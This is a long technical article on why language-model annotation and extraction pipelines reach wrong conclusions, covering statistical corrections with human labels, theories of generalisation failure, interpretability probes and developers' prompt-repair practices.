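The researchers fitted a statistical model to about 1.4 million results to find out what predicted a wrong conclusion. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the explained variance. It omits two minor combinations of factors.

| Predictor | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Whether there was a significant difference to find | 56.6% |
| Task | 20.8% |
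| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| Accuracy of the labels (F1) | 7.7% |
| Model | 2.5% |
| Whether the prompt included worked examples | 0.1% |
| Whether the prompt was detailed or brief | 0.01% |

Error rates approached 70% near p = 0.05, and Baumann and colleagues call closeness to the significance threshold the strongest predictor of wrong conclusions. But it ranks first only when combined with whether there was a significant difference at all. By itself, it accounts for only 10.2% of the variation that the predictors explain, and all the predictors together explain just 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong.

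The prompt accounts for only a tiny share of wrong conclusions, so a researcher who already has a reasonable prompt is unlikely to prevent many of them by adding worked examples or more detail. Checking whether the model misses more cases in one group than in the other would probably be a better use of time.

Prompts may still matter, because the study compared only reasonable ones, taken from earlier research or written from the original labelling guidelines. It therefore could not show how much a poor prompt would affect the results. None of the prompts left out important requirements, the change that lowered compliance in the omission experiment described earlier.

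The analysis also attributes some of the prompt's influence to other factors. If a better prompt makes the labels more accurate, the benefit counts under accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge. If the guidelines define "ideology" vaguely, every prompt based on them may be vague too, and the resulting errors count under the task. The 20.8% for tasks could therefore include a good deal of specification failure. The two prompt features in the table don't capture changes in wording that keep the same amount of detail and number of examples.

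Accuracy differed by more than 10 points on average between a model's best and worst prompt for a task, though some of that spread may be a scoring artefact of the kind described earlier. Much smaller changes in accuracy can change a study's conclusion. If a new prompt wording raised the share of dialect complaints that the model finds from 70% to 80%, overall accuracy would rise only from 90.5% to 92%, but the false gap would shrink from 6 points to 3 and would no longer be significant.

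A dishonest researcher could exploit this by trying many combinations of model and prompt and reporting only one. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant result. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the effect, and for about 68%, at least one reversed it. With only the seven best models, the figures fell to 69.7% for false positives, 68.1% for hidden effects and 19.9% for reversed effects. Because both the model and the prompt varied, these figures don't measure how much paraphrasing alone can change a result.

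Researchers can guard against selecting a model and prompt for the results they give by choosing both in advance and reporting every combination they try. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends labelling the same texts with several models, several prompts and repeated runs. This reveals unstable conclusions, but not errors that all the models share.

### Newer models

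The models that Baumann and colleagues tested are now at least a year old, and most are small by current standards. Larger models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but the gains levelled off. Llama's rate of wrong conclusions was 5 points lower with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 did about equally well with 32 billion and 72 billion.

Studies from 2026 support the earlier findings but are not conclusive. The replications by Yang and Wang included newer open models, such as GPT-OSS 120B and Olmo-3-7B, and the estimates still depended heavily on the choice of model. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalysed another published text study with a range of methods and found that a language model's size did not correlate with its performance. Several models failed to return a usable label for some prompts or texts, even after repeated attempts. A support vector machine,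 a much older kind of classifier, performed as well as several of the neural networks.

Today's strongest models would probably catch most of the remote jobs that a 7-billion-parameter model missed. But no model can fix errors in the human labels or determine which meaning of a vague category the researcher intended. The rate of wrong conclusions measured this way would therefore stay above zero even for a model that read every text perfectly.

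### Correcting the estimate with human labels

Correcting all the results with a single estimate of the model's error rates fails when those rates differ between groups, as with the lenient judge described earlier. In the email example, this correction would widen the false gap from 6 points to 8. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar risk in content moderation, where errors may be more common in posts that many people see.

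A better method uses a random sample of human labels from each group. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general framework for this. Let g be the model's label for a text and z the human label, each 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise. With U texts that only the model has labelled and L texts that both have labelled, the estimated share is

θ̂ = (1/U) · Σ g + (1/L) · Σ (z − g),

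where the first sum covers the U texts and the second covers the L texts. The first term is the model's answer and the second is its average error, measured on the sample. For the dialect emails, the model reports 24.5%. Human labels will be 5.5 points higher on average, which brings the estimate to 30%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the estimate that multiplies g by a weight λ in both sums. This version is unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the model's labels are. With a suitable λ, it is also at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

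The next table applies this to 1,000 emails per group, of which people label 200. The true gap is zero.

| Method | Average estimated gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 6 points | ± 3.9 |
| Human labels only | 0 points | ± 9.0 |
| Both, with λ = 1 | 0 points | ± 7.4 |
| Both, with the best λ | 0 points | ± 6.5 |

The correction removes the bias but leaves a wide margin of error, so even the best version would detect a real gap of 6 points less than half the time. It reduces false positives but misses more real effects, and only more human labels or a more accurate model would improve this tradeoff. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists, likewise finds that corrected estimates can be better than estimates from human labels alone if the model's labels are accurate enough.

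Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, applies the same idea to each text. It replaces the label with

g + (R / π) · (z − g),

where R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher chose it for human labelling. If people label one text in five, each error they find counts five times, to stand in for the errors in texts they did not read. The researcher then runs the planned analysis on the adjusted values. The method allows deliberate oversampling of unusual texts, as long as every text has a known chance of selection above zero.

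Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method from *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), which has people label more of the texts that the model is likely to have mislabelled. Without correction, false positive rates were 30% to 38%, even when the researchers mixed some human labels in with the model's. The related method reduced them to about 5% with only 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced them substantially. But the corrections increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall error rate of about 20%, which was lower than that of any method that used the model's labels.

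*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports better results for the corrections. In three comparisons, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning both beat expert labels alone, although design-based supervised learning did worse than expert labels on a misinformation dataset. The results may differ from those of Baumann and colleagues partly because this study measured how far the estimates were from the reference values, whereas Baumann and colleagues counted changes in significance. A researcher who needs a yes or no answer from borderline data has more reason to pay for extra human labels than one who wants a rough estimate of a large effect.

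All these methods depend on the quality of the human labels. When a person coded job postings with the salary visible, the labels tracked pay about three times as steeply as when the salary was hidden, though Farahat calls the difference suggestive, not conclusive. The people who label the sample should therefore not see the outcome the study compares. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) allows for imperfect annotators by having an adjudicator check a random part of the sample and adding a second correction based on the results.

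For text without reliable human labels, Hansen (2026) proposes testing whether a model can reconstruct a passage from its labels without changing the meaning. Passing this test could show that the labels capture what the text is about, but not that the model makes equally many errors in each group.

Correcting the estimate also doesn't change the labels on individual texts. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* lists tasks that need a label for each document as unsuited to its method. In the email example, the correction restores the true share of complaints in both groups, but 30% of the complaints in dialect still have the wrong label. A pipeline that forwards complaints to a support team would still fail to forward those emails.

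## Explanations from theory and from inside the models

A developer can correct a count of complaints without knowing why the model missed so many written in dialect. There are several theories about why such failures happen, and two studies from 2026 look for causes inside the models. The most useful explanation would predict which inputs will fail, because almost any theory can account for the Musk email after the model has got it wrong.

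### A limit on errors after a shift

The classical result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their first example is a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users and then sorts the mail of a new one. For any rule in a chosen class of possible rules,

error on new emails ≤ error on old emails + d/2 + λ.

Any two rules from the class may disagree at different rates on the old emails and the new ones. The distance d between the two sets of emails is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair of rules, so it lies between 0 and 2. It matters because two rules that always agree on the old emails get the same score there, but wherever they disagree on the new ones, at least one is wrong.

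The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on the old and new data that any single rule in the class can achieve. It is large when the right answer for the same input changes between the two. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. If that phrase is the whole text of 10% of the reviews in each set, every rule gets those reviews wrong in one set or the other, so λ is at least 0.1. Specification failures therefore show up mostly in λ, while d limits how badly a rule can generalise.

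The theorem covers yes/no answers, but its argument uses only disagreements between rules, so it extends to names. Suppose one rule returns the name in the "From" line and another returns the most famous name anywhere in the email. They agree on every email that mentions nobody famous and disagree on every email about Musk, so d is 2. If the pipeline gets 2% of the old emails wrong, the theorem's upper bound on its error rate for the Musk emails is 102%, which allows any result from all correct to all wrong.

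Estimating d from samples loosens the limit further. With m emails from each set and a confidence of 1 − δ, the theorem adds

4 · √[(2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

where v (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the class of rules is. With 10,000 emails from each set, 95% confidence and a v of only 10, this adds 57 percentage points. Any class that includes a large language model is far more flexible than that. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that guarantees of this general type can be valid but numerically loose.

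The theorem is even harder to apply when the training data are unknown. If the "old" data are the model's training data, nobody outside the company can calculate the error on them or their distance from the new emails. A developer can use the tested emails as the old data instead, because the theorem holds for any rule in the class, however it was learned. But the theorem still only limits the average error, and it doesn't identify which emails are likely to fail. Distance can also be a poor guide to average error. In the study of chatbot prompts described earlier, user groups differed less than time periods did by one measure, yet the models did worse than their oracles twice as often across user groups.

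### Prompting as a guess about the task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed that a prompt works as evidence about which task is under way:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt), summed over the possible tasks.

They supported this with small models trained on artificial text in which a hidden "concept" governed each document. Their theory concerns worked examples in a prompt, but the same reasoning can apply to instructions.

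Suppose a model has learned two tasks, naming an email's sender and naming the person a text is about. The second is 20 times as common in its training data. The instruction "Extract the sender's name" is 1,000 times as likely to accompany the first task, but an email that reads like a news story about Musk is 33 times as likely to accompany the second. Multiplying these factors gives the odds in favour of the right task:

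| | Ordinary email | Email that reads like news about Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 |
| After the instruction | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| After the email's text | 50 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Probability of the right task | 98% | 60% |
| Probability with an extra rule that is ten times as likely under the right task | 99.8% | 94% |

These invented numbers reproduce the 98% and 60% accuracies from the earlier email example if the model picks a task at random, in proportion to each task's probability. If it always chose the more probable task, it would get both emails right, but it would fail every time on an email whose text favoured the wrong task by more than 50 to 1.

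The last row is relevant to the redescription objection. A rule that a competent reader doesn't need, such as "ignore names in the body", still raises accuracy by 34 points on the odd email but by less than 2 on the ordinary one.

Nobody knows the real values of the quantities set here at 20, 1,000 and 33, so someone could choose values that make this account fit any failure. Testing it requires measuring them beforehand.

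Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, come close to such a test. They took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each question ten times without extended reasoning. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 adults got 50.5% and 80.5% right, respectively. Since most people found the plain answer, most of the models' errors look like generalisation failures.

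The researchers also measured how well each model had memorised each riddle, by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking it to continue word for word. Models were more likely to solve the original version of a riddle they remembered better (an odds ratio of 1.43) and less likely to solve the altered version (0.76). A developer could measure this before asking the altered question, so it helps predict which inputs will fail. But the effect is modest, and familiarity doesn't always mislead a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, took most of the altered riddles literally.

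### Probable and improbable answers

A related theory concerns how probable the answer is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the fact that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

When a task has only one right answer, P(output) should make no difference, because no other output fits the input. But if a model estimates the fit imperfectly, several outputs remain plausible, and the one with the highest P(output) has an advantage.

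They tested this on eleven tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13, is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. The probable sentences came from a news site. For less probable ones, a program replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and for the least probable it also shuffled the words. GPT-4's accuracy varied as follows:

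| What varied | Task | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into Pig Latin, common or rare version | 42% | 23% |
| The output | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| The output | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding into rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

The mistakes often replaced strange text with more ordinary text. When the right answer contained "Annathon" and "our Copyright Users", GPT-4 wrote "Annabeth" and "our Prophetic Users". A pipeline that made the same kind of mistake would change a sender's rare surname to a common one.

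These models are now outdated, and their accuracies don't describe current ones. But McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from the training objective and then confirmed them, an advantage the shift bound lacks. They predicted only that improbable answers would be harder than probable ones, not how often either would fail.

More recent work on the cipher supports parts of the account. According to *Strategy-Induct* (2026), earlier tests found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on common shifts and worse on rare ones. Its method automatically writes better instructions for the task, and these helped most with the rare shifts. We would expect this from the Bayesian example, but the paper offers a simpler explanation. The new instructions tell the model what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*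 (2026) uses the cipher to isolate a model's prior. It gives the model random strings of letters, with the 26 possible shifts as the candidate answers. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so a stable preference must come from the model. A developer could measure a classification pipeline's defaults similarly by giving it inputs that fit none of the categories.

### What changed with reasoning models

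Models that reason at length before answering could avoid these effects, for instance by decoding a cipher one letter at a time. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

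o1 had much less trouble with rare tasks. It scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, though the rarer second-letter version took far more reasoning tokens. On harder problems, accuracy differed again. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

Later studies used other tasks, with mixed results. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models with questions about plausible and implausible sentences with complex grammar. On easy questions about the most complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and 13.7 for plausible ones, so it made the model rely less on what usually happens. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences.

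Reasoning can also lead a model to solve a familiar problem instead of the one it was given. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. One puzzle resembles Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits but states that the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and calculated the Fibonacci sequence.

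On the puzzles, Qwen3-235B was right 64.5% of the time without reasoning and 38.0% with it. Misreading doesn't explain the drop, because an LLM judge found that the reasoning version interpreted the conditions correctly in 97% of its attempts, and it was right in only 38.5% of those. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy also fell with reasoning, from 73.3% to 52.8%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way.

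The models sometimes assumed that an odd condition was a typing error. A human solver might suspect the same, so some of these questions may be less clear than they look. With hints such as a statement that the problem contained no typing errors, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered competition problems rose from 29.6% to between 36% and 43%, still well below its 72.8% on the originals. The models in this study all date from 2025 or earlier, and the riddle study tested newer ones only without extended reasoning, so neither study shows how the newest reasoning models handle such questions.

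Counting is one task where reasoning has helped little. In 2023, GPT-4 answered 30 when asked to count a list of 30 letters and also when the list had 29. McCoy and colleagues attributed the error to 30 being more common in text. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items. They defined a model's capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Beyond a model's capacity, many wrong answers were round numbers. This looks like the same bias towards common outputs, but Dai and Fan didn't test that explanation. In the 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning it on didn't change the median capacity but used about 224 times as many tokens.

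Unlike the theories, a model's measured capacity predicts fairly precisely which inputs will fail. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range a tenth as wide as the capacity. But the measurement has to match the input closely, since one model could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Few pipelines count identical symbols, so a developer would need to find the equivalent limit for the actual task, such as how many complaints the model can merge correctly.

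### Equally good models that differ on new inputs

In the Musk example, the "From" rule and the famous-name rule get the same score on ordinary emails. If a model's training data contained only ordinary emails, nothing in it would favour the right rule. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued that this problem is widespread. Their term "underspecification" refers to training that leaves a model's behaviour open, not to unclear prompts.

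In one set of experiments, researchers trained the same kind of model several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models scored about equally on ordinary test data but differed more on new kinds of input. For example, models that detect eye disease performed similarly on photographs from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

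This could explain why one model fails on an email that an equally accurate model handles correctly. It also fits the finding that nonsense text worsened answers to different exam questions in different models, but this is weak support because those models also differed in size and training data. Few people can afford to train a large language model many times to isolate the effect of chance.

This account suggests a way to search for emails that will fail, though it can't predict which ones will. A developer can run several models with similar test scores on new emails and read the ones on which they disagree. If the prompt allows only one correct answer, any disagreement means that at least one model is wrong. For example, if two models each got 40% of the unusual emails wrong, independently, and always returned the famous name when they failed, disagreement would reveal 60% of the first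 model's errors on those emails. Models with similar training data probably share more of their errors, so disagreement would reveal fewer.

### Features that unusual text activates

Internal methods look for signs of trouble in a model's activations. The study by Suresh and colleagues, which trained a small model on stories without typos, used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of "features" from a list of thousands, with only a few active at once. If x is the original activations, z the strengths of the features and x̂ the reconstruction,

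z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz,

where W, b and D are learned numbers and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises heavy use of features.

On text like its training data, the autoencoder should need few features and reconstruct the activations well. Suresh and colleagues combine both signs in an "energy score":

F = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · log[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ].

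The first part is the reconstruction error divided by its typical size, s. The second part adds up the active features, giving more weight to those with a small pᵢ, the share of the time that feature i is active in the training text.

When every word contained a typo, the small model's activations used nearly 30% more features than for clean text. With typos in 20% of words, the energy score was higher for a random altered text than for a random clean one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The corresponding figures were 76% for a standard statistical distance and 57% for the model's own uncertainty. With typos in 80% of words, the energy score separated altered from clean text almost perfectly.

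Detecting unusual text is easier than predicting wrong answers. When 5% of the words in exam questions had typos, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano's fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. Llama also used more features as the typos increased. But these are averages, and the number of typos could explain both trends. A convincing test would compare questions with the same number of typos and check whether the model fails more often on those where it uses more features.

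Memorisation may explain part of Llama's drop in accuracy. On a version of the exam designed to exclude questions that appeared in training data, its accuracy fell by only 7.4 points even with typos in 75% of words. Typos in the older questions may have disrupted the model's recall of their exact wording.

Suresh and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training Llama to produce similar features for error-filled speech transcripts and clean versions of the same passages. Its accuracy on questions about the error-filled transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But its accuracy on the clean versions also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap narrowed by only about one point. Most of the improvement seems to come from Llama getting better at the task in general.

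The energy score also measures how far an input is from the autoencoder's training text, which may differ from the emails the developer tested. An email about Musk in clean, everyday English could easily get a low score and still lead the pipeline to name the wrong sender.

### Interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, break a model's answer down into contributions from combinations of words. One of their examples is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Let v be the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer. The interaction between the two words is

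I = v(both words) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither),

where the researchers mask the missing words. If the four values of v are 2.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the interaction is 1.7, so almost all of the effect comes from the two words appearing together. The same method works for larger combinations, and all the interactions add up to the model's actual score.

One study tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions under five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. It divided the change in each strong interaction between two templates by the interaction's average size, giving a score from 0 (no change) to 2. The models' average scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 corresponds to a change in size by a factor of about 4.5. However, the measure penalizes small effects heavily, because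 any interaction that changes sign scores 2, however weak it has become.

When a new template changed the model's answer, about half of the strong interactions changed sign and at most 7% stayed similar. But most interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same, so instability is a poor predictor of whether a particular answer will change.

The averages are more useful for comparing models. Interactions were more stable in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when the prompt included a worked example. These factors mainly stabilised interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable to begin with and hardly improved. This might help explain why models struggle with inputs that require combining many details, but the study doesn't test that.

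It is also less relevant to pipelines than its title suggests. Qin and colleagues varied the template while keeping each question the same, whereas a pipeline uses the same template on different inputs. The calculation needs the correct answer, which a developer doesn't have for new emails, and the number of masked versions doubles with each added word. Ten words need 1,024 versions and 20 need about a million, although shortcuts such as grouping words can reduce this. The interactions add up exactly for any function, so the exact match is no evidence that the model really combines words in this way.

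Changing a model's activations tests a cause more directly than describing them does, as the edits in the hiring audits showed. To study counting in six open models, Dai and Fan replaced the activations for the last few items in a list with those from a list of a different length, and the model carried on from the other list's count. In lists too long for a model to count, activations in its early layers still rose with the true number of items, but the later layers didn't turn this into the right answer. A similar experiment on the Musk email would replace the activations for "Elon Musk" in the body with those for an unknown name and check whether the model then returned the right sender.

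## What developers observe and which repairs work

Most developers never inspect a model's internals. They read some outputs, change something and run the pipeline again. Each change is a small test of what caused a failure, although few developers design it as one.

### Watching developers at work

*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* reports two studies of how people build language-model pipelines. In the first, ten people with experience of language models each used the DocWrangler editor for about an hour, thinking aloud as they analysed medical conversations, presidential debates or their own documents. All ten started writing prompts without first reading the documents.

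Participants then changed what they wanted after seeing the outputs. One got long summaries of debate topics, realised that short ones would be better, and added an instruction to be brief. Another, a doctor who was extracting symptoms, noticed that a few outputs also included the patient's medical history and rewrote the prompt to request it every time.

The second study used logs of more than 1,500 pipeline runs on a public version of the editor. The researchers compared consecutive versions of a pipeline that users created within five minutes of each other. Prompts became more specific in 47% of cases and simpler in 16%, and kept a similar level of detail in the rest. One user started with "Extract the information from the ledger", and the editor's assistant expanded it into ten lines naming the exact fields.

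People often start with incomplete prompts, but neither study shows how many bad outputs this caused. The researchers had no answer key, so they couldn't measure accuracy before and after an edit. Participants also changed their goals as they edited their prompts, and an output that looked better after an edit might have looked better on a second run without the edit.

The errors that participants noticed seem to have had different causes. The model listed "muscle aches" as a patient's symptom when only the doctor had mentioned them, in a question. That looks like a generalisation failure, much like naming Musk as the sender. The model also copied a dose of "200g" from a transcript that should have read "200mg". This was an error if the user wanted a correction but not if they wanted a faithful copy, and the prompt probably didn't specify which. For every conversation, the model also answered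 that the patient trusted the doctor. This may have been correct, but nobody could tell without labels.

### Criteria that change during grading

In a 2024 study of criteria drift, Shankar and colleagues watched people discover what they wanted while grading outputs. Most of the nine practitioners graded outputs from a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 to extract up to three well-known entities from a tweet. The prompt included the rule "Do not extract hashtags as entities".

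That rule is ambiguous when a tweet contains "#Nike". One participant wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The researchers' tool gave both the same automatic check, which searched the output for a "#" and so matched only the second participant's grades. The prompt did not specify what to do with "#Nike", so by the criterion proposed earlier, neither answer would be a generalisation failure.

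Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants began by rejecting any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided that only most of the entities had to be proper nouns.

Adding a grading criterion can reveal something missing from the prompt, while relaxing one lowers the failure count without changing the model's behavior. If a developer grades the old prompt's outputs several days before the new prompt's, the difference in results may therefore reflect a change in the developer's standards. The safest remedy is to regrade both sets with the final criteria, without knowing which prompt produced which output.

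Participants had at most 40 minutes, so it is unclear whether their criteria would have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. That may depend on the task, since there is less to discover about who sent an email than about what counts as a well-known entity, which is a matter of taste.

### The order that Husain and Shankar recommend

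If people can't list their criteria in advance, they can't write all their tests in advance either. *Should I practice eval-driven development?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) advises developers to write automatic tests for errors they have discovered, not errors they imagine.

The first step is to read outputs. Husain and Shankar recommend a varied pool of about 100 records of the pipeline's work. The developer should annotate at least 30 of them personally before asking a model to find similar cases, then group the notes by type of failure and count each type. The developer can stop reading when new records no longer reveal new types.

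Thirty emails are too few to reliably catch rare failures. If 2% of emails are unusual and fail, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of including none of them, and a random sample of 100 still has a 13% chance. Deliberately choosing varied emails should help. Husain and Shankar also keep some random records in every batch, because a targeted search tends to find only the problems the developer already knows about.

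The second step is to add any missing instructions to the prompt. According to hamel.dev's *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025), many teams discover that a model doesn't meet preferences they never specified, such as short responses. The third step is to build automatic evaluators for the failures that persist. Checks in ordinary code come first because they take less work. An LLM judge needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, so it should be reserved for persistent generalisation failures.

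OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) recommends a similar cycle, starting with about 50 failing outputs. It also suggests making test inputs harder by adding irrelevant information, mistakes or slang. But it credits the cycle to Shankar and Husain's course, so the guide isn't independent support. The advice comes from teaching and consulting, and none of these guides reports a trial of it.

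The order makes sense as a way to save money. It also helps technically minded people resist a temptation that Strick van Linschoten describes, to take refuge in the generalisation gap because it offers so many tools to play with. It is weaker as a diagnosis, because it treats any failure that disappears after a prompt edit as a specification failure, even if every competent reader had understood the original prompt. So the developer should show the prompt to some readers before editing it.

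Microsoft's *Turn eval results into the right fixes* matches symptoms to repairs. For example, it recommends clarifying the requirements when the output introduces unsupported details. But a model can also invent details when the requirements are clear, so the symptom doesn't establish the cause. Microsoft's advice to change one area and rerun the same tests before changing another is more useful, because a developer who changes both the prompt and the model between tests won't know which change worked.

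### What a successful repair reveals

A repair that works on new inputs narrows down the cause but rarely identifies it on its own, because most repairs change more than one thing.

| What works on fresh inputs | Likely cause of the failure | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a missing rule | The prompt | Readers already understood, and the rule only made the right reading more prominent |
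| A stronger model with the same prompt | The first model's generalisation | The stronger model's defaults happen to match an unstated preference |
| Smaller steps | The model's generalisation | The new prompts contain new instructions |
| Worked examples | Either | The examples convey a rule that the prompt omits |
| Further training | The model's generalisation | The training labels convey a rule that the prompt omits |

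Developers can rule out most other explanations for why a repair worked by asking readers what the original prompt required. If the readers agree on the right answer, the prompt was not missing a rule. When the repair split the task into smaller steps, the developer can also put the new instructions into the original one-step prompt. If that works equally well, the improvement did not come from splitting the task.

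### Splitting a task into smaller steps

Shankar, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *DocETL*, provide the most detailed trial of smaller steps. DocETL is the system that runs DocWrangler's pipelines. It can also rewrite them automatically, without any labelled examples:

1. DocETL goes through the pipeline from start to finish. For each step, a model writes a checking prompt, such as one that asks whether a summary includes every instance of misconduct in a police record, and applies it to a sample of outputs. If the outputs pass, DocETL leaves the step alone.
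2. If they don't, it tries rewrites from a list of 13 types. One type cuts a long document into chunks, adds context from neighbouring chunks and merges the results. Another gives each part of a complicated instruction its own model call. A third has one call criticise the output and another revise it. A model writes the new prompts, and DocETL immediately checks each new step in the same way.
3. It runs the candidate versions on sample documents, choosing long documents more often. A model rates the outputs, and the six best versions go on to head-to-head comparisons.
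4. The version with the most wins replaces the original step.

One test involved extracting 41 types of clause from 50 legal contracts. The original pipeline used one GPT-4o-mini call for all 41. DocETL replaced this with 21 calls, each covering one to three related types.

| | One call | 21 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the experts' clauses found | 43.0% | 71.9% |
| Share of extracted clauses that were right | 34.1% | 40.1% |
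| Average length of an extract | 49 characters | 163 characters |
| Cost of the run | $0.08 | $1.46 |

The search for the better version cost another $1.58.

The original prompt described every clause type in a sentence, so most of the missed clauses look like generalisation failures caused by asking for too much at once. But the third row suggests that some clauses were counted as missed because the extracts were too short. The model had no examples to show how much text to extract, and an extract counted as correct only if the text it shared with the experts' version made up more than 15% of all the text in either. A 49-character extract from a clause of more than about 330 characters would fail that test even if it came from the right place. Shankar and colleagues found that the methods compared similarly at other thresholds, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Testing the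 one-call prompt with "return the whole clause" added would have shown how much of the gain came from length.

Splitting improved some results but not others. In another test, the model had to pick ten positive and ten negative reviews of a video game from a list of 300 and put them in date order. DocETL's version worked in chunks and added a round of criticism. The share of invented review numbers fell from 46.5% to 31.2%, and the date order improved, but accuracy in labeling reviews as positive or negative fell slightly, from 66.4% to 65.0%. Each list was too long for the model, so the one-call version lost the middle. The gains may therefore come partly from processing all the reviews.

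In a third test, the task was to list the locations for each type of event in 733 files on paranormal events. The first version produced near-duplicate types such as "UFO Sighting" and "Category: UFO Sighting". DocETL added a step that merged them, which left 83 types. A fixed list of types in the prompt might have achieved the same, so this repair is not evidence of a generalisation failure. The next change is better evidence, because the model found 435 locations instead of 298, with no loss of precision, when it collected them from batches of 41 files instead of all the files at once.

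Automatic rewriting can also fail badly. The researchers examined 30 rewrites of the contract task. Two-thirds found more of the clauses than the original and 47% were more precise, but 20% had critical errors. Some left out the slot for the document, so the model had no text to analyse. DocETL's judge was fairly good at rejecting bad versions, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between its verdicts and the accuracy scores. The judge would be less useful when it makes the same error as the pipeline, as it might with the Musk email.

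These experiments date from September 2024 and mostly used a small model. Current models can handle far more in one call, so the gains from splitting would probably be smaller now, except in pipelines that still use small models to save money.

### Optimisers, worked examples and further training

A prompt optimiser is a program that tries many versions of a prompt, scores each on labelled examples and keeps the best. Husain and Shankar consider it useful for final improvements once good tests exist, but point out that it can't discover new kinds of failure.

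A prompt optimiser that picks the highest-scoring version of a prompt also tends to overestimate that version's accuracy. Suppose twenty versions all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. If the optimiser scores each on 50 emails, the best will appear to be about 90% accurate. The developer will then see accuracy drop by about ten points on new emails, even if they are no more unusual than the old ones.

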